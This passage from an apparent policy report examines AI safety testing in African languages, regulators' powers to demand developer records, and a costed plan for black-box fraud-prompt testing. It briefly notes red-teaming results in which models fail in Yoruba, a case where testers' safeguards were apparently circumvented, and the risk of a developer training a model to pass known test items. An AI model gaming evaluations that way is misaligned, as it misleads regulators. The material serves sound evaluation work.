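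The agents did much worse than the chat models had. Depending on the language, the larger model passed between 33 and 57 per cent of the tasks and the smaller one between 14 and 35 per cent. The overall pass rate was slightly higher in English, but only because of the larger model, and no language was consistently safer across all kinds of task. Some failures had little to do with safety. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks, sometimes because of faults in the simulated tools. A pass rate that counts such failures makes an agent look less safe, and more useful to a criminal, than it is.

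Marking was a bigger problem for Kiswahili. The exercise used two models as judges, and they disagreed with human reviewers on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Seah and colleagues found that the judges were usually more lenient than people. A developer that marked its Kiswahili tests this way and published the score could unintentionally overstate its model's safety.

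In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found that Kenya progressed from checking and analysing Kiswahili answers to designing tasks, but they found no record that it ran a model in either exercise. Another institute ran the Kenyan tasks and scored them with its own instruments. A lack of money can't fully explain this, because there is no record of Canada running a model either. The documents don't show whether either country chose its role, but Kenya's participation is not evidence that it could repeat the exercises alone.

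Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and found that none documented access to a model before its release. When local researchers find a serious fault, the developer has already decided to release the model without that evidence.

### Safe, or unable to understand?

The usual measure of safety is how often a model refuses harmful requests, but it can mislead badly in a language the model barely knows. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), researchers gave a model 500 harmful prompts in Hausa before doing any safety training of their own, and it refused all of them. However, an automated judge rated 96.2 per cent of the refusals as low quality, and the model was also unhelpful on 74.4 per cent of harmless prompts. It often failed to engage with the Hausa at all, so most of its apparent safety came from its poor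 grasp of the language.

Weakness in a language can also lower a model's refusal rate. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), three open-weight models that refused many English prompts never refused a Yoruba one. GPT-4o Mini's refusal rate fell by 46 percentage points between English and Yoruba. The answers were not always harmful, because the models were often too weak in Yoruba to give any useful help. The refusal rate was a poor guide to safety for the three open-weight models, as it was for another model that refused everything in Hausa.

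A model's poor command of a language is unreliable protection against misuse. A model that can't write coherent Hausa is of little use to a fraudster who works in Hausa, but its successor may be fluent. If the developer improves the model's Hausa without extending its safety training to Hausa, the new version could be more dangerous than the old one. A regulator should therefore treat a good safety result in a language as out of date once the model becomes much better at that language.

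But better comprehension doesn't have to reduce safety. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood the prompts well and resisted most attacks in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin.

Tests of newer models support this. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset in ten African languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. A model drafted scenarios set in particular African countries, and native speakers judged whether they were plausible and culturally authentic. Each scenario was used to produce two harmless requests and two harmful ones. The team translated these from English and had people check them. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored other models' answers out of 100 for safety and language quality.

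| Model | Safety: African languages | Safety: English | Language quality: African languages | Language quality: English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The two commercial models kept most of their English-language safety in African languages, but the two open-weight models lost much of theirs. That loss matters for a clinic or start-up that chooses a small open-weight model because it can run without an internet connection. Even GPT-5.6 Luna's shortfall nearly tripled, from 1.2 points below full marks in English to 3.3 points in the African languages.

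These scores may be unreliable because the judge was a model from the same company as the winner. People checked only a sample of its marks, and the joint exercises had found automated judges unreliable in Kiswahili, though with older models. Because the English prompts also described African situations, the gap in the table reflects the change of language but not any further loss from moving a test designed around American life to Ghana.

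AfriGuard also covers the separate filters that businesses put in front of a model to catch harmful requests. Nearly half of the specialised filters scored about 53 out of 100 or less at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in the African languages. Some missed harmful requests, and others blocked too many harmless ones. A Kenyan bank could buy a safe model, add a poor filter and turn away honest customers who write in Swahili.

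Measuring a model's general ability is different from measuring its safety, but the two are easy to confuse. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), by the same lead researchers, compiles results on tasks such as translation, mathematics and reading comprehension. GPT-4.1, now an old model, averaged 81 per cent in English and 67 per cent across 14 African languages. A developer could close that gap without testing whether the model refuses to help a fraudster in Igbo. When a system card reports a multilingual score, a regulator should check whether it measures ability or safety and which languages the average covers, since a strong result in French could hide a weak one in Wolof.

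### Which risks deserve scrutiny

Some Africans who work on AI policy think the debate about frontier models misses the main problem. Orembo (2026), who serves on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, argues in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* that international efforts concentrate on model risk rather than deployment risk. Model risk comes from what a model can do, such as help with a biological weapon or deceive its testers. Deployment risk comes from how particular institutions use a system in a particular society. Orembo's examples of deployment risk include credit scoring that shuts out informal workers, an automated welfare system with no appeal and a medical translator that fails in a language nobody tested.

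A model can pass every frontier safety test and still cause these harms. Orembo adds that common safety measures rely on surrounding institutions. A transparency report, for example, is useful when journalists read it, a data protection authority can act on it and a court can order compensation. Where these institutions are weak, the same report may have no effect.

Orembo accepts that model risks are legitimate concerns. The disagreement is over how much attention countries with few experts should give them. Cecil Abungu, who co-wrote the paper with Ireri, had already taken a position in a 2024 paper with four colleagues, *Why Global South Countries Need to Care about Highly Capable AI*. One reason the later paper gives is that if someone used a model to design a toxic agent, countries with strained health services would find its release especially hard to contain.

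Orembo's priorities suit a small regulator in some ways. Deployment harms are already happening, local people can document them, and the regulator can usually act against the bank or ministry responsible. The British and American institutes already test for biological and cyber dangers, so a small team in Lilongwe would add little by repeating their work. But those institutes have no particular duty to study how a capability would affect Malawi, and if no African official follows model risks, perhaps nobody will study this until after an attack.

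The two papers also treat slow harms differently. Ireri and colleagues deliberately exclude them by defining severe AI risks as sudden, whereas Orembo describes exclusion from credit or welfare as "slow violence" that can be existential for the people affected. A credit-scoring system that wrongly rejected a million market traders over ten years would be a very serious harm, but not a severe AI risk under Ireri and colleagues' definition. That definition is reasonable for choosing tests of sudden catastrophe but would be a bad way to set a consumer regulator's priorities.

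In their own statements, African governments tend to emphasise development more than safety, a different imbalance from the one Orembo sees abroad. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 speeches, press releases and other public statements issued by ten African governments and the African Union between 2023 and 2026. They also rated the African Union's AI strategy and the national AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries (their introduction says twelve). All thirteen countries rated high for their emphasis on development. On safety, Nigeria and Morocco rated high, five countries fell in the middle, and Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin and Mauritania rated low.

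When the documents did discuss risks, they mostly covered disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs, which largely arise from how AI is deployed. They paid little attention to the concentration of power, dependence on foreign technology or the risks of increasingly capable models.

These ratings rest on Iluobe and Selvan's judgement, and public documents are an imperfect guide to what officials do. They rated Ethiopia's strategy medium-high on safety but its public statements low, so a chapter on risk in a national strategy doesn't show that ministers give the subject much weight. They also left out some material because of language and translation problems. In November, after they had published, President Ramaphosa called for independent evaluation of advanced AI, so official positions may be changing.

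If both accounts are right, safety institutes abroad study what models can do, African governments worry about how people use them, and few people examine the two together, though many of the worst cases involve both. Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability was a model risk, and Britain's institute measured it. How much damage a similar model could do in South Africa depends on how quickly local banks fix their software. That is closer to a deployment risk, and the Prudential Authority is much better placed than Britain's institute to assess it.

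## What African law lets a regulator demand

To get a record from a developer, a regulator needs the legal power to ask for it, jurisdiction over the company and some way to penalize refusal. A regulator may have some of these without the others. A Kenyan official might have the right to ask OpenAI for its failed safety tests, and a court might agree that Kenyan law applies to the company, but OpenAI could still decide that it would lose less by ignoring the request than by answering it.

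### What Kenya's Bill would do

Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, sponsored by Senator Karen Nyamu, would give a new AI Commissioner very broad power to demand information. *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, by the Nairobi law firm Oraro, reproduces the bill's clauses with comments. Clause 11 would let the Commissioner enter premises on reasonable notice, summon people, and require "records, documents or information relating to artificial intelligence systems". It has no exception for low-risk systems or foreign companies. As written, it would let the Commissioner ask a developer how many safety tests a model failed, how much Swahili was in its training data, and which incidents the company had found since release.

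Clause 16 would bar the Commissioner's staff from disclosing, without lawful authority, what they learn. A developer would probably insist on this anyway. Oraro thinks the ban is so broad that it could interfere with the office's annual reports.

The duties that apply without a request are narrower. Clause 25 classifies AI systems as unacceptable, high, limited or minimal risk. High-risk systems are those used in critical sectors, including healthcare, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration. A triage tool that a Kenyan company builds on an OpenAI model and sells to hospitals would be high-risk. ChatGPT itself would not clearly be, although a doctor in the same hospital could ask it the same triage question.

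Kenya's Bill has no clause specifically covering general-purpose models. It defines generative AI, but uses the term mainly to deal with deepfakes. According to the law firm Bowmans, its risk classes are loosely modelled on the EU's AI Act. Kenya's drafters did not copy that Act's separate duties for general-purpose models. A minister might be able to fill the gap without going back to Parliament, because the Bill leaves the exact categories to regulations and its list of high-risk sectors is open-ended, introduced by the word "including". Unless that happens, a developer's main duty for a general chatbot would be to tell users about its purpose, its limitations, its use of automation and the steps taken against bias.

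More practically, the record-keeping duty can fall on a company that does not have the records. Under clause 26, the provider or deployer of a high-risk system must keep records of its training datasets, outputs and performance for at least five years. A company counts as the provider if it commissions a system and sells it under its own name. The Kenyan company with the triage tool is therefore the provider, and must keep records of training data that only OpenAI has. HapaKenya's *Kenya’s proposed AI Bill is a threat to innovation and freedom* (2026) reports this objection from critics, who fear that using models such as GPT or Llama could become legally risky or impossible. The critics are right on this point, although the article also criticises features that are not in the Senate's text. A better clause would require the supplier of the underlying model to hand over specified facts, and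 would excuse a local company that had asked for them and been refused.

Press reports have made the Bill sound stricter than it is. TechCabal's *Kenya moves to criminalise unapproved “high-risk” AI deployment* (2026) quotes a rule against developing, deploying or operating a high-risk system "without the approval of the commission", with jail terms of up to three years. Neither the rule nor the three-year term appears in the text that Oraro reproduces or in the Senate's digest, Parliament of Kenya's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026). Both documents require a risk assessment before deployment but not approval, set a maximum jail term of two years, and create a commissioner rather than a commission. HapaKenya's *A summary of the Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026) describes an AI Authority that is also missing from the Senate's version, so some journalists may have worked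 from another draft.

The Senate's version has a drafting mistake that a developer's lawyers could exploit. Clause 35 lists the offences, but the penalties attach to offences under "section 34", which is about public bodies. The digest repeats the mistake. A judge might well treat it as an obvious misprint, but the first prosecution shouldn't have to depend on that.

### A Bill that may not survive

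The Bill had its first reading on 2 April 2026, and the Senate's technology committee was due to report by 2 May. It reported on 7 October and recommended that the Senate not proceed, according to iAfrica's *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (2026). The committee wanted to wait for a national AI policy that the ICT ministry was still finishing. Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, gives more weight to the committee's concern that heavy penalties and constant compliance work would drive local developers out of a young market.

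A bill can still proceed after a committee recommends against it. Senators could have accepted or rejected the advice at the second reading, listed for 26 November, but iAfrica found no published outcome by 1 December.

The ministry's draft policy goes further than the Bill in regulating foreign companies. iAfrica reports that it would extend to AI systems abroad whose outputs people use in Kenya, similar to a rule in the EU's AI Act. But a policy binds nobody until Parliament puts it into law. *Kenya's AI governance framework continues to take shape* (Issaias and Khaoma, 2026) describes the policy as a roadmap for changing existing laws, so AI rules may be spread across several statutes.

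In February, three petitioners asked Kenya's High Court to order the state to produce an AI policy framework and to bar it from deploying high-risk AI systems in the meantime. They argued that the Data Protection Act of 2019 has no specific rules on explaining automated decisions or assessing high-risk algorithms, according to Nation.Africa's *Case seeking to compel State to develop AI framework certified urgent*. The judge certified the case as urgent but refused to halt any AI system before hearing the other side. iAfrica's *Kenya's Senate Debates AI Bill That Would Criminalize Deepfakes* dates the order to 6 February, while Nairobi Leo's *Court Issues Fresh Orders Affecting AI Use in Kenya* (2026) gives 5 February.

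The order therefore gave regulators no new power over developers, but it may still lead to new law. In November the High Court gave the state until 13 May 2027 to complete its AI laws and policy, iAfrica reports. If senators drop Nyamu's Bill, they will have to replace it fairly soon.

### Can Kenya reach a company with no office there?

Neither Oraro's text nor the Senate's digest includes a clause on companies outside Kenya. The Bill defines a provider as anyone who "places" an AI system "on the market", and the Commissioner could argue that OpenAI does this when it sells subscriptions to Kenyans. OpenAI could reply that Parliament's laws normally apply only within Kenya unless Parliament says otherwise. The Commissioner might win in court, but adding a clause on foreign companies to the Bill would cost much less than a lawsuit.

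Kenya's Data Protection Act covers companies not established in Kenya if they process the personal data of people who are there. Kenyan courts have also been willing to hear cases against foreign technology companies. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that content moderators could sue Meta in Kenya, although the company argued that it was not resident and did no business there.

A regulator that wins on jurisdiction still has to enforce the judgment. American courts generally do not collect another country's fines, so a Kenyan fine against a company with no assets in Kenya may go unpaid. The power to enter premises is also of little use when the company's servers are in Iowa.

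Kenya requires foreign sellers of digital services to register for value-added tax even if they have no office there. A company that files Kenyan tax returns could presumably also fill in a form about its models, although the form might require information the company considers a trade secret.

### Thirty seconds of revenue

The highest fine in the Bill is 5 million shillings, or about $38,000. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That quarter had 92 days, or 7,948,800 seconds, so the company earned about $1,258 a second:

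$38,000 / $1,258 per second ≈ 30 seconds

Even this overstates the penalty for withholding information, because the top fine applies to offences such as deploying a high-risk system without a risk assessment. A company that refused to hand over records would more likely be charged with obstructing the Commissioner, which carries a maximum fine of 1 million shillings, or about $7,600. OpenAI earned that much every six seconds. If its lawyers charged $1,000 an hour, one eight-hour day of preparing a response would cost more than the fine.

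The Commissioner would have some other ways to put pressure on a company. The company could face more than one charge, and the Bill allows administrative fines, with the amounts to be set by regulations. Directors who knew of an offence and did too little to prevent it could also go to prison. Prison is a serious threat to the director of a Kenyan lender, but much less so to a director who lives in San Francisco and does not plan to travel to Kenya.

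A flat maximum fine is too low for OpenAI and too high for a small Kenyan company, which might have to close if it lost $38,000. The Senate committee's complaint that the penalties are harsh is therefore right, and so is the complaint that they are trivial. Fines set as a percentage of turnover would address both. At 1 per cent, a start-up that earns $100,000 a year would pay $1,000, while OpenAI would owe $100 million on that one quarter's revenue. Ngugi mentions fines based on annual turnover, but they are not in the text that Oraro reproduces.

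A larger fine gives a regulator little leverage if it is unlikely to collect the money. A developer will compare the cost of disclosure with the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If Kenya raised the maximum to $100 million but the company saw only a one in 10,000 chance of paying, the expected fine would be $10,000.

The government could instead threaten to block the service. That became harder in July 2026, when the High Court struck down a power that let a government committee block websites and applications it suspected of hosting unlawful content. HapaKenya's *High Court declares 2 sections of the Cybercrimes Amendment Act as unconstitutional* (2026) reports that the judge objected to the lack of safeguards and court oversight. In ARTICLE 19's *Press Release on Landmark High Court Victory for Digital Rights* (2026), the petitioners welcomed the ruling as a protection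 for free expression online. They had a point, because a power to block ChatGPT over missing paperwork could also be used to block a newspaper. The ruling leaves room for a block with a judge's approval, but Kenyan users would be the first affected, and the government would have to explain to them why they had lost a chatbot over a dispute about test records.

### What existing laws have extracted

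Data protection and competition authorities can demand information from AI developers without an AI statute. Their powers cover only part of what a developer knows, but authorities have already used these powers on large foreign companies.

| Law | What the regulator can ask about | Does it reach companies abroad? | Pressure it can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya's AI Bill (not passed) | Any AI system | Not stated | Up to KES 5 million or two years in prison |
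| Kenya's Data Protection Act | Use of personal data | Yes, if they process data of people in Kenya | Up to KES 5 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is lower |
| Nigeria's competition and consumer law | Unfair treatment of consumers and abuse of market power | Yes, if they supply services in Nigeria | Up to 10% of turnover |
| South Africa's competition law (market inquiries) | Anything that may harm competition in a market | Yes, if the effect is felt in South Africa | Binding remedies, subject to appeal |

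Kenya's data protection law gives the regulator, the ODPC, something close to an early look at a risky product. An organisation that plans high-risk processing of personal data must assess the effects and submit its report 60 days before it starts. The ODPC's *AI Guidance Note* (2026), published in July, lists AI uses that trigger such an assessment. A hospital that wanted to run patients' records through a chatbot might therefore have to submit a report first. But the hospital would write the report itself, and could include only what the developer had told it.

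The regulator's fines are modest. It issued 51 determinations in 2024, and the average fine was about 522,000 shillings (roughly $4,000, or three seconds of OpenAI's revenue), according to Kenyan Digest's *High Court Questions ODPC Power to Award Compensation, Sets Aside KSh1.25m Award*. The regulator has also ordered companies to compensate people, but the judge in that case, which involved a Nairobi healthcare business, doubted whether the Act lets it do so. While the regulator is still arguing in court about its powers, it will find it hard to take on a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

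Nigeria has gone much further. In 2021 its competition and consumer protection commission and its data protection authority began investigating WhatsApp's new privacy policy. During the 38-month investigation, WhatsApp's owner, Meta, supplied documents and its lawyers met the commission repeatedly. The commission concluded that Meta had shared Nigerians' data without proper consent and had treated them worse than users in other places with similar laws. It fined the company $220 million in July 2024, and a tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025.

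The fine equalled about 12 hours of Meta's 2024 revenue, which is small but far more than 30 seconds' worth. Meta took it seriously enough to tell a court that it might have to shut down Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria. In a separate case, the data protection authority fined Meta $32.8 million in February 2025 over targeted advertising and other uses of personal data. Meta settled that case in October 2025 and kept operating in the country.

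These cases show that an African regulator can get documents, money and changes in behaviour from an American technology company, but neither case was about how Meta trains or tests its AI models. Meta also had much to lose in Nigeria, where tens of millions of people use its services and local businesses pay to advertise to them. A developer that earns little there could leave more easily. If a regulator began investigating a model on the day of its release and took 38 months, it would probably finish after the developer had withdrawn the model.

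South Africa's Competition Commission used a different tool, the market inquiry, which examines how a whole market works and doesn't require the commission to accuse anyone first. In October 2023 it opened an inquiry into digital platforms and the news media that covered AI companies as well as search engines and social networks. One question was how chatbots use publishers' articles, both in answering users and as training data, which is one of the subjects developers publish least about.

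The inquiry's final report came out in November 2025, with a package from Google worth 688 million rand (about $40 million) over five years to support South African media. The commission's provisional report had suggested far more, 300 million to 500 million rand a year. The process gave officials a reason to question AI companies about their use of news content, and gave publishers a chance to contest the answers. It couldn't easily have covered whether a model helps with phishing in isiZulu, since that has little to do with competition. Companies can also claim confidentiality for what they hand over, so the commission may learn things it can't pass on to a bank supervisor.

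Regulators could combine these routes. A data protection authority can ask whose personal information went into training, a competition authority can ask where the content came from, and a consumer authority can ask whether the company had evidence for the safety claims it advertised. The last question seems underused. If a developer tells Nigerians that its chatbot is safe for children, the regulator can ask for evidence from Nigeria as ordinary consumer protection, without needing a theory of frontier AI.

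### What trade agreements rule out

Many modern trade agreements stop governments from demanding a program's source code (its human-readable instructions) as a condition of market access. Software companies want this protection because some governments might pass the code to local rivals.

African leaders adopted the African Continental Free Trade Area's Protocol on Digital Trade in February 2024. It bars a member state from making access to source code a condition for importing, selling or using software that belongs to someone from another member state. The protocol allows disclosure on legitimate public-interest grounds, which a separate annex is meant to define.

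The rule would do little to stop Kenya from questioning OpenAI. It covers owners from other states that are party to the agreement, so a Nigerian software company could use it against Kenya but an American one generally couldn't. It also binds only the states that ratify the protocol. American companies would need protection under a separate agreement with the United States, and Morocco is the only African country that has a full free trade agreement with the United States. That agreement dates from 2004, before source-code clauses became common.

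A regulator also needs source code less than it needs information such as a list of failed tests, an incident report or the share of Hausa in the training data, none of which is source code. The code that runs a frontier model reveals little about what the model will do, because the model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights. A developer might argue that the weights deserve the same protection as source code, and some agreements outside Africa do extend that protection to algorithms. A regulator can avoid this argument by asking for the test results first.

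African negotiators should still read these clauses carefully in future agreements. A broad ban on demanding "algorithms" or "technical information" could prohibit requests that are legal today. An exception for investigations may not cover a regulator that wants to examine a model before release, when no investigation has begun.

### Should a model need approval before release?

A government could ban the release of a frontier model until the regulator had approved it, rather than request documents one at a time. This would be stricter than the EU's rules for general-purpose models, which don't require prior approval. Supporters of an approval requirement have to show that a model can do serious damage before a regulator could react, that an examination would reveal the danger, that the regulator could act on what it found, and that developers would comply.

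The claim about sudden damage is true of some dangers. A model that finds software flaws could help criminals rob a bank in Kampala within days of release, and withdrawing the model afterwards would not recover the money. The claim is less convincing for an unfair credit-scoring system, which a regulator can stop and whose decisions it can often reverse. The claim is also true of open-weight models, since nobody can recall a download, but an approval rule in Uganda would not keep Ugandans from downloading a model released in China.

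A single honest test can also considerably reduce the chance of a hidden flaw, and tests in local languages might reveal faults that the developer never looked for. But an approval applies to the version the regulator examined. If the developer later changes the model or its filters, the regulator must either examine it again or let the old approval stand for a product it hasn't seen.

Critics fear that approval would turn into paperwork, and a simple calculation with invented figures supports them. Suppose that 15 developers each release or substantially change four models a year, and that a regulator has two qualified examiners who each work 220 days. Each model would then get about seven days of one examiner's time. Testers spent thousands of hours on Claude Fable 5's safeguards, and somebody apparently still found a way round them. In seven days, an examiner would mostly be checking that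 the forms were complete. Approval could also do harm, because a bank whose chatbot misled its customers could point out that the state had approved the model.

Whether developers would submit to a Kenyan approval process depends on the size of the market. Meta and Apple both delayed AI features in the European Union because of its rules, even though the EU has about 450 million people and far more spending power than Kenya. Some developers would probably skip the Kenyan process, at least at first. If the rule covered only new models, Kenyans would lose less, since they could keep using the previous ones. But a delay of even a few months would hurt Kenyan programmers who compete with Indian ones. People determined to use a new model could often do so through a foreign account.

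The United States could also retaliate. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and regulations aimed at American technology companies. In August 2025 he threatened further tariffs and limits on access to American chips for countries that have digital taxes or rules. If Kenya applied its approval rule equally to Chinese models, it could say that it was not discriminating, but that might not help, because many of the digital taxes Trump objected to also formally applied to companies of any nationality.

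Together, these objections defeat a general approval rule for a single country with a small market and few examiners. They are much weaker against a rule for particular uses. A health ministry could require approval before a clinic uses a model to suggest drug doses, and a central bank could require it before a lender lets an AI agent move money. Nigeria's clearance rule for federal purchases already works roughly like this. iAfrica reports that the Central Bank of Kenya, in draft guidelines, asks banks that use advanced AI to weigh explainability and bias. In a later version, the central bank could turn this request into specific questions for the banks' suppliers.

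The applicant would then be a clinic or a bank with a local licence, so the regulator would have jurisdiction and could easily collect a fine. The bank would have to show which version of the model it planned to use, how many safety tests that version had failed and whether anyone had run the tests in Swahili. If OpenAI wouldn't answer, the bank could ask Google. A developer that stayed silent would then lose the sale, and the economic theory of disclosure depends on such a penalty. But a small clinic has little bargaining power on its own, so the regulator should write the questions once and have every applicant send developers the same list.

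This approach doesn't cover a student who opens ChatGPT on a phone, or criminals, who won't apply for approval. For those cases, a duty to notify the regulator of a release and to report serious incidents would burden developers less than an approval rule and give them less reason to stay away.

### South Africa's unused leverage

South Africa arguably has leverage that it hasn't used. It has the largest economy in Africa, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google have all built cloud data centres there. All three sell access to frontier models, either their own or those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Data centres are expensive to build and can't be moved if the rules change, and their owners depend on South African authorities for land, electricity and water.

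The South African government is also a large customer. It could refuse to buy AI services from suppliers that won't disclose a standard set of test results, and its bank supervisor could ask lenders to do the same. South Africa's banks are big enough for developers to want their business. In April, Capitec was already talking directly to Anthropic about access to Mythos. The country also produces most of the world's platinum, which manufacturers use in hard disks and many other products.

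Procurement and bank supervision are less risky forms of leverage than platinum exports or data centres, because the state would only be setting terms for its own purchases and for firms it already licenses. A supplier that disliked the terms could decline the contract without leaving the country. Threatening to withhold platinum to see a safety evaluation would be absurd, since it would put miners out of work and offend car-making countries. New conditions on existing data centres could deter the next investor, who can choose Kenya or Nigeria instead, and the centres' owners could point out that they employ South Africans and pay tax in the country.

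To use this leverage, the South African government needs to know what it wants. Its draft AI policy collapsed over fictitious references before anyone could use it in negotiations. The action plan that President Ramaphosa promised in November could include a short list of records that a supplier must provide with any frontier model sold to the state: the version tested, the number of safety tests run and failed, the results in South African languages, and any serious incident since release. The government could require these records without a new statute, and if Google, Microsoft or Amazon refused, it might lose the sale to a competitor that agreed.

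## What a small regulator can test for itself

A regulator that has never seen a developer's files can still open an account and ask the model questions. This is called black-box access, and anyone with a bank card can get it. A small team could estimate how often a new model helps write a bank scam in Hausa for about $8,000, nearly all of it wages. The team would learn little about abilities the model doesn't readily show, and it couldn't start until the model was publicly available.

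### Staff and budgets

Kenya's data protection authority, the ODPC, had 10 employees in 2021, The Standard reported. By the year to June 2025, it had roughly 100. This estimate is based on the Office of the Auditor-General's *Report of the Auditor-General on Office of the Data Protection Commissioner*, which says two employees with disabilities made up about 2 per cent of the workforce. The ODPC's budget that year was 860 million shillings (about $6.6 million). It spent 205 million on staff, or around $16,000 per employee.

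Those employees resolved 1,988 complaints, carried out 46 audits and reviewed 76 assessments of risky data processing. The ODPC lists losing staff among its main risks, because industry wants the same experts. Engineers who can test AI models are even harder to keep. Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised senior technical posts at about £145,000, roughly 12 times the ODPC's average.

South Africa's Information Regulator also had about 100 employees in early 2025 and planned to hire another 40, according to the law firm Michalsons. *InfoReg accelerates digital projects despite budget constraints* (Malinga, 2025) reported that the regulator was expanding despite a shortage of money. It enforces laws on both access to information and personal data. Its *Annual Performance Plan 2025/2026* (2025) records 1,727 reports of security breaches in a year and forecasts 2,500 for the next, or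 about ten every working day.

According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the Nigeria Data Protection Commission had 38,661 major data handlers on its register in 2025 and ran 146 investigations, one for every 265 organisations. It ran 213 investigations the year before.

| Body | Staff | Money per year | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya's ODPC | Roughly 100 | KES 860 million ($6.6 million) | Personal data |
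| Nigeria's commission | No figure found | ₦4.99 billion ($3.3 million) in compliance revenue, which is income and not a budget | Personal data |
| South Africa's Information Regulator | About 100 | R136 million ($7.5 million) | Personal data and access to information |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | About £66 million ($88 million) | Testing and research on advanced AI |
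| EU AI Office | More than 125 | Part of the European Commission's budget | Enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and AI policy |

The ODPC can't match the British institute, which has about 13 times its budget and spends all of it on AI. But three people at the ODPC's average pay would cost about $48,000 a year, less than 1 per cent of its budget, so it could set up a small testing team if it can find the people.

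### What access costs

Ireri and colleagues treat the price of paid access as a serious barrier for African institutions. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. The paper assumes a minimum of $10 per million output tokens and a project that needs 50 million of them, and arrives at a bill that could reach $6,000 a month. The right figure is much lower:

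50 million tokens × $10 per million = $500

The published figure of $6,000 a month is exactly 12 times too high, so Ireri and colleagues may have calculated the annual cost and labelled it monthly. The mistake changes the conclusion, because $6,000 a month would pay for four or five average ODPC employees, while the correct figure of $500 is less than half the cost of one.

A real bill would be somewhat higher. The newest models often cost more than $10 per million tokens, and the regulator also pays for its questions and for failed runs. Many models write out reasoning that the user never sees, which developers usually bill as output. Text in African languages also tends to use more tokens than the same text in English. Even so, 50 million tokens allows a lot of testing, enough for 50,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each.

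To run an open-weight model on its own machines, a regulator has to buy hardware instead of paying usage fees. Ireri and colleagues estimate that a machine for a mid-sized model, with about 70 billion parameters, costs $4,500 to $9,000. The largest models need a cluster costing $40,000 to $300,000 or more, even refurbished. The ODPC spent about $590,000 on property and equipment in 2024/25. It could easily buy the smaller machine, but a $300,000 cluster would take about half of that year's spending, before electricity and a technician.

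Britain's AI Security Institute offers Inspect, a free software tool for building tests that others can repeat. A team supplies the tasks and the scoring rule, and Inspect runs the tasks on the model and scores the answers.

### Three hundred prompts in five languages

Suppose Nigerian officials want to know whether a new chatbot helps fraudsters who target bank customers. They decide to test it in English, Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. The data protection commission has had the country's data protection law translated into three of these, so it should know where to find translators.

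Fraud investigators write 300 requests that a criminal might make, based on as many different real scams as they can. They decide in advance what counts as a failure, such as a message that a bank customer might believe. Translators adapt the requests into the other four languages. The team sends each request once and records the date, the settings and the exact model version. Two fluent graders then mark every answer without seeing each other's marks.

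If all 300 Hausa answers are acceptable, the model may still fail sometimes. But if its true failure rate were 1 per cent, a clean run would be unlikely:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

If none of the 300 answers is a failure, the regulator can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. This estimate comes from the "rule of three", a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of trials when there are no failures. With three failures, the upper limit would be about 2.6 per cent.

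The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the investigators wrote only 30 scams and reworded each one ten times, and the model treated every version of a scam alike, they would have only 30 independent trials and an upper limit of about 10 per cent. The result also applies only to requests like those in the test, and a fraudster who keeps rephrasing a refused request will succeed more often than someone who asks once.

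Each language needs its own result. Finding no failures in all 1,500 answers would put the average failure rate below 0.2 per cent, but the rate in Hausa could still be higher. Testing five languages also makes it more likely that at least one will show no failures by chance. If the true rate were 1 per cent in every language, the chance of this would be 22 per cent.

The table shows the cost of the whole exercise. The working times and the wage of $15 an hour are assumptions, and the wage is well above the ODPC's average of around $9.

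| Item | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | 1,500 answers of 1,000 tokens, at $10 per million | $15 |
| Writing the requests | 300 at 15 minutes each: 75 hours | $1,125 |
| Adapting them into four languages | 1,200 at 10 minutes each: 200 hours | $3,000 |
| Grading | 1,500 answers, two graders, 5 minutes each: 250 hours | $3,750 |
| Total | 525 hours of work | $7,890 |

Together, the model's 1,500 answers cost as much as one hour of one grader's time. The total would rise by less than 2 per cent if the model were ten times as expensive, but it would more than triple if the test were about drug doses and the experts charged $50 an hour.

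A team could save on human grading by using a second model as the grader. Ireri and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which cheaper models do most of the work and escalate only the hard cases. But the institutes' joint exercise found that automated judges were usually more lenient than people and especially unreliable in Kiswahili. A lenient judge passes answers it should fail, and nobody would normally read the answers it passed, so people should also check a random sample of them.

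### Time and the power to act

Ireri and colleagues point out that a highly localised test may be more accurate but arrive too late to affect decisions. The team can reduce the delay by doing the writing and translating, which take 275 of the 525 hours, before it knows which model is coming. On release day it could collect the answers in an afternoon. Ten graders would need about 25 hours each, so a result within a week is realistic. The team should keep some requests secret and replace others regularly, because a developer that learned them could train its next model to refuse those and little else.

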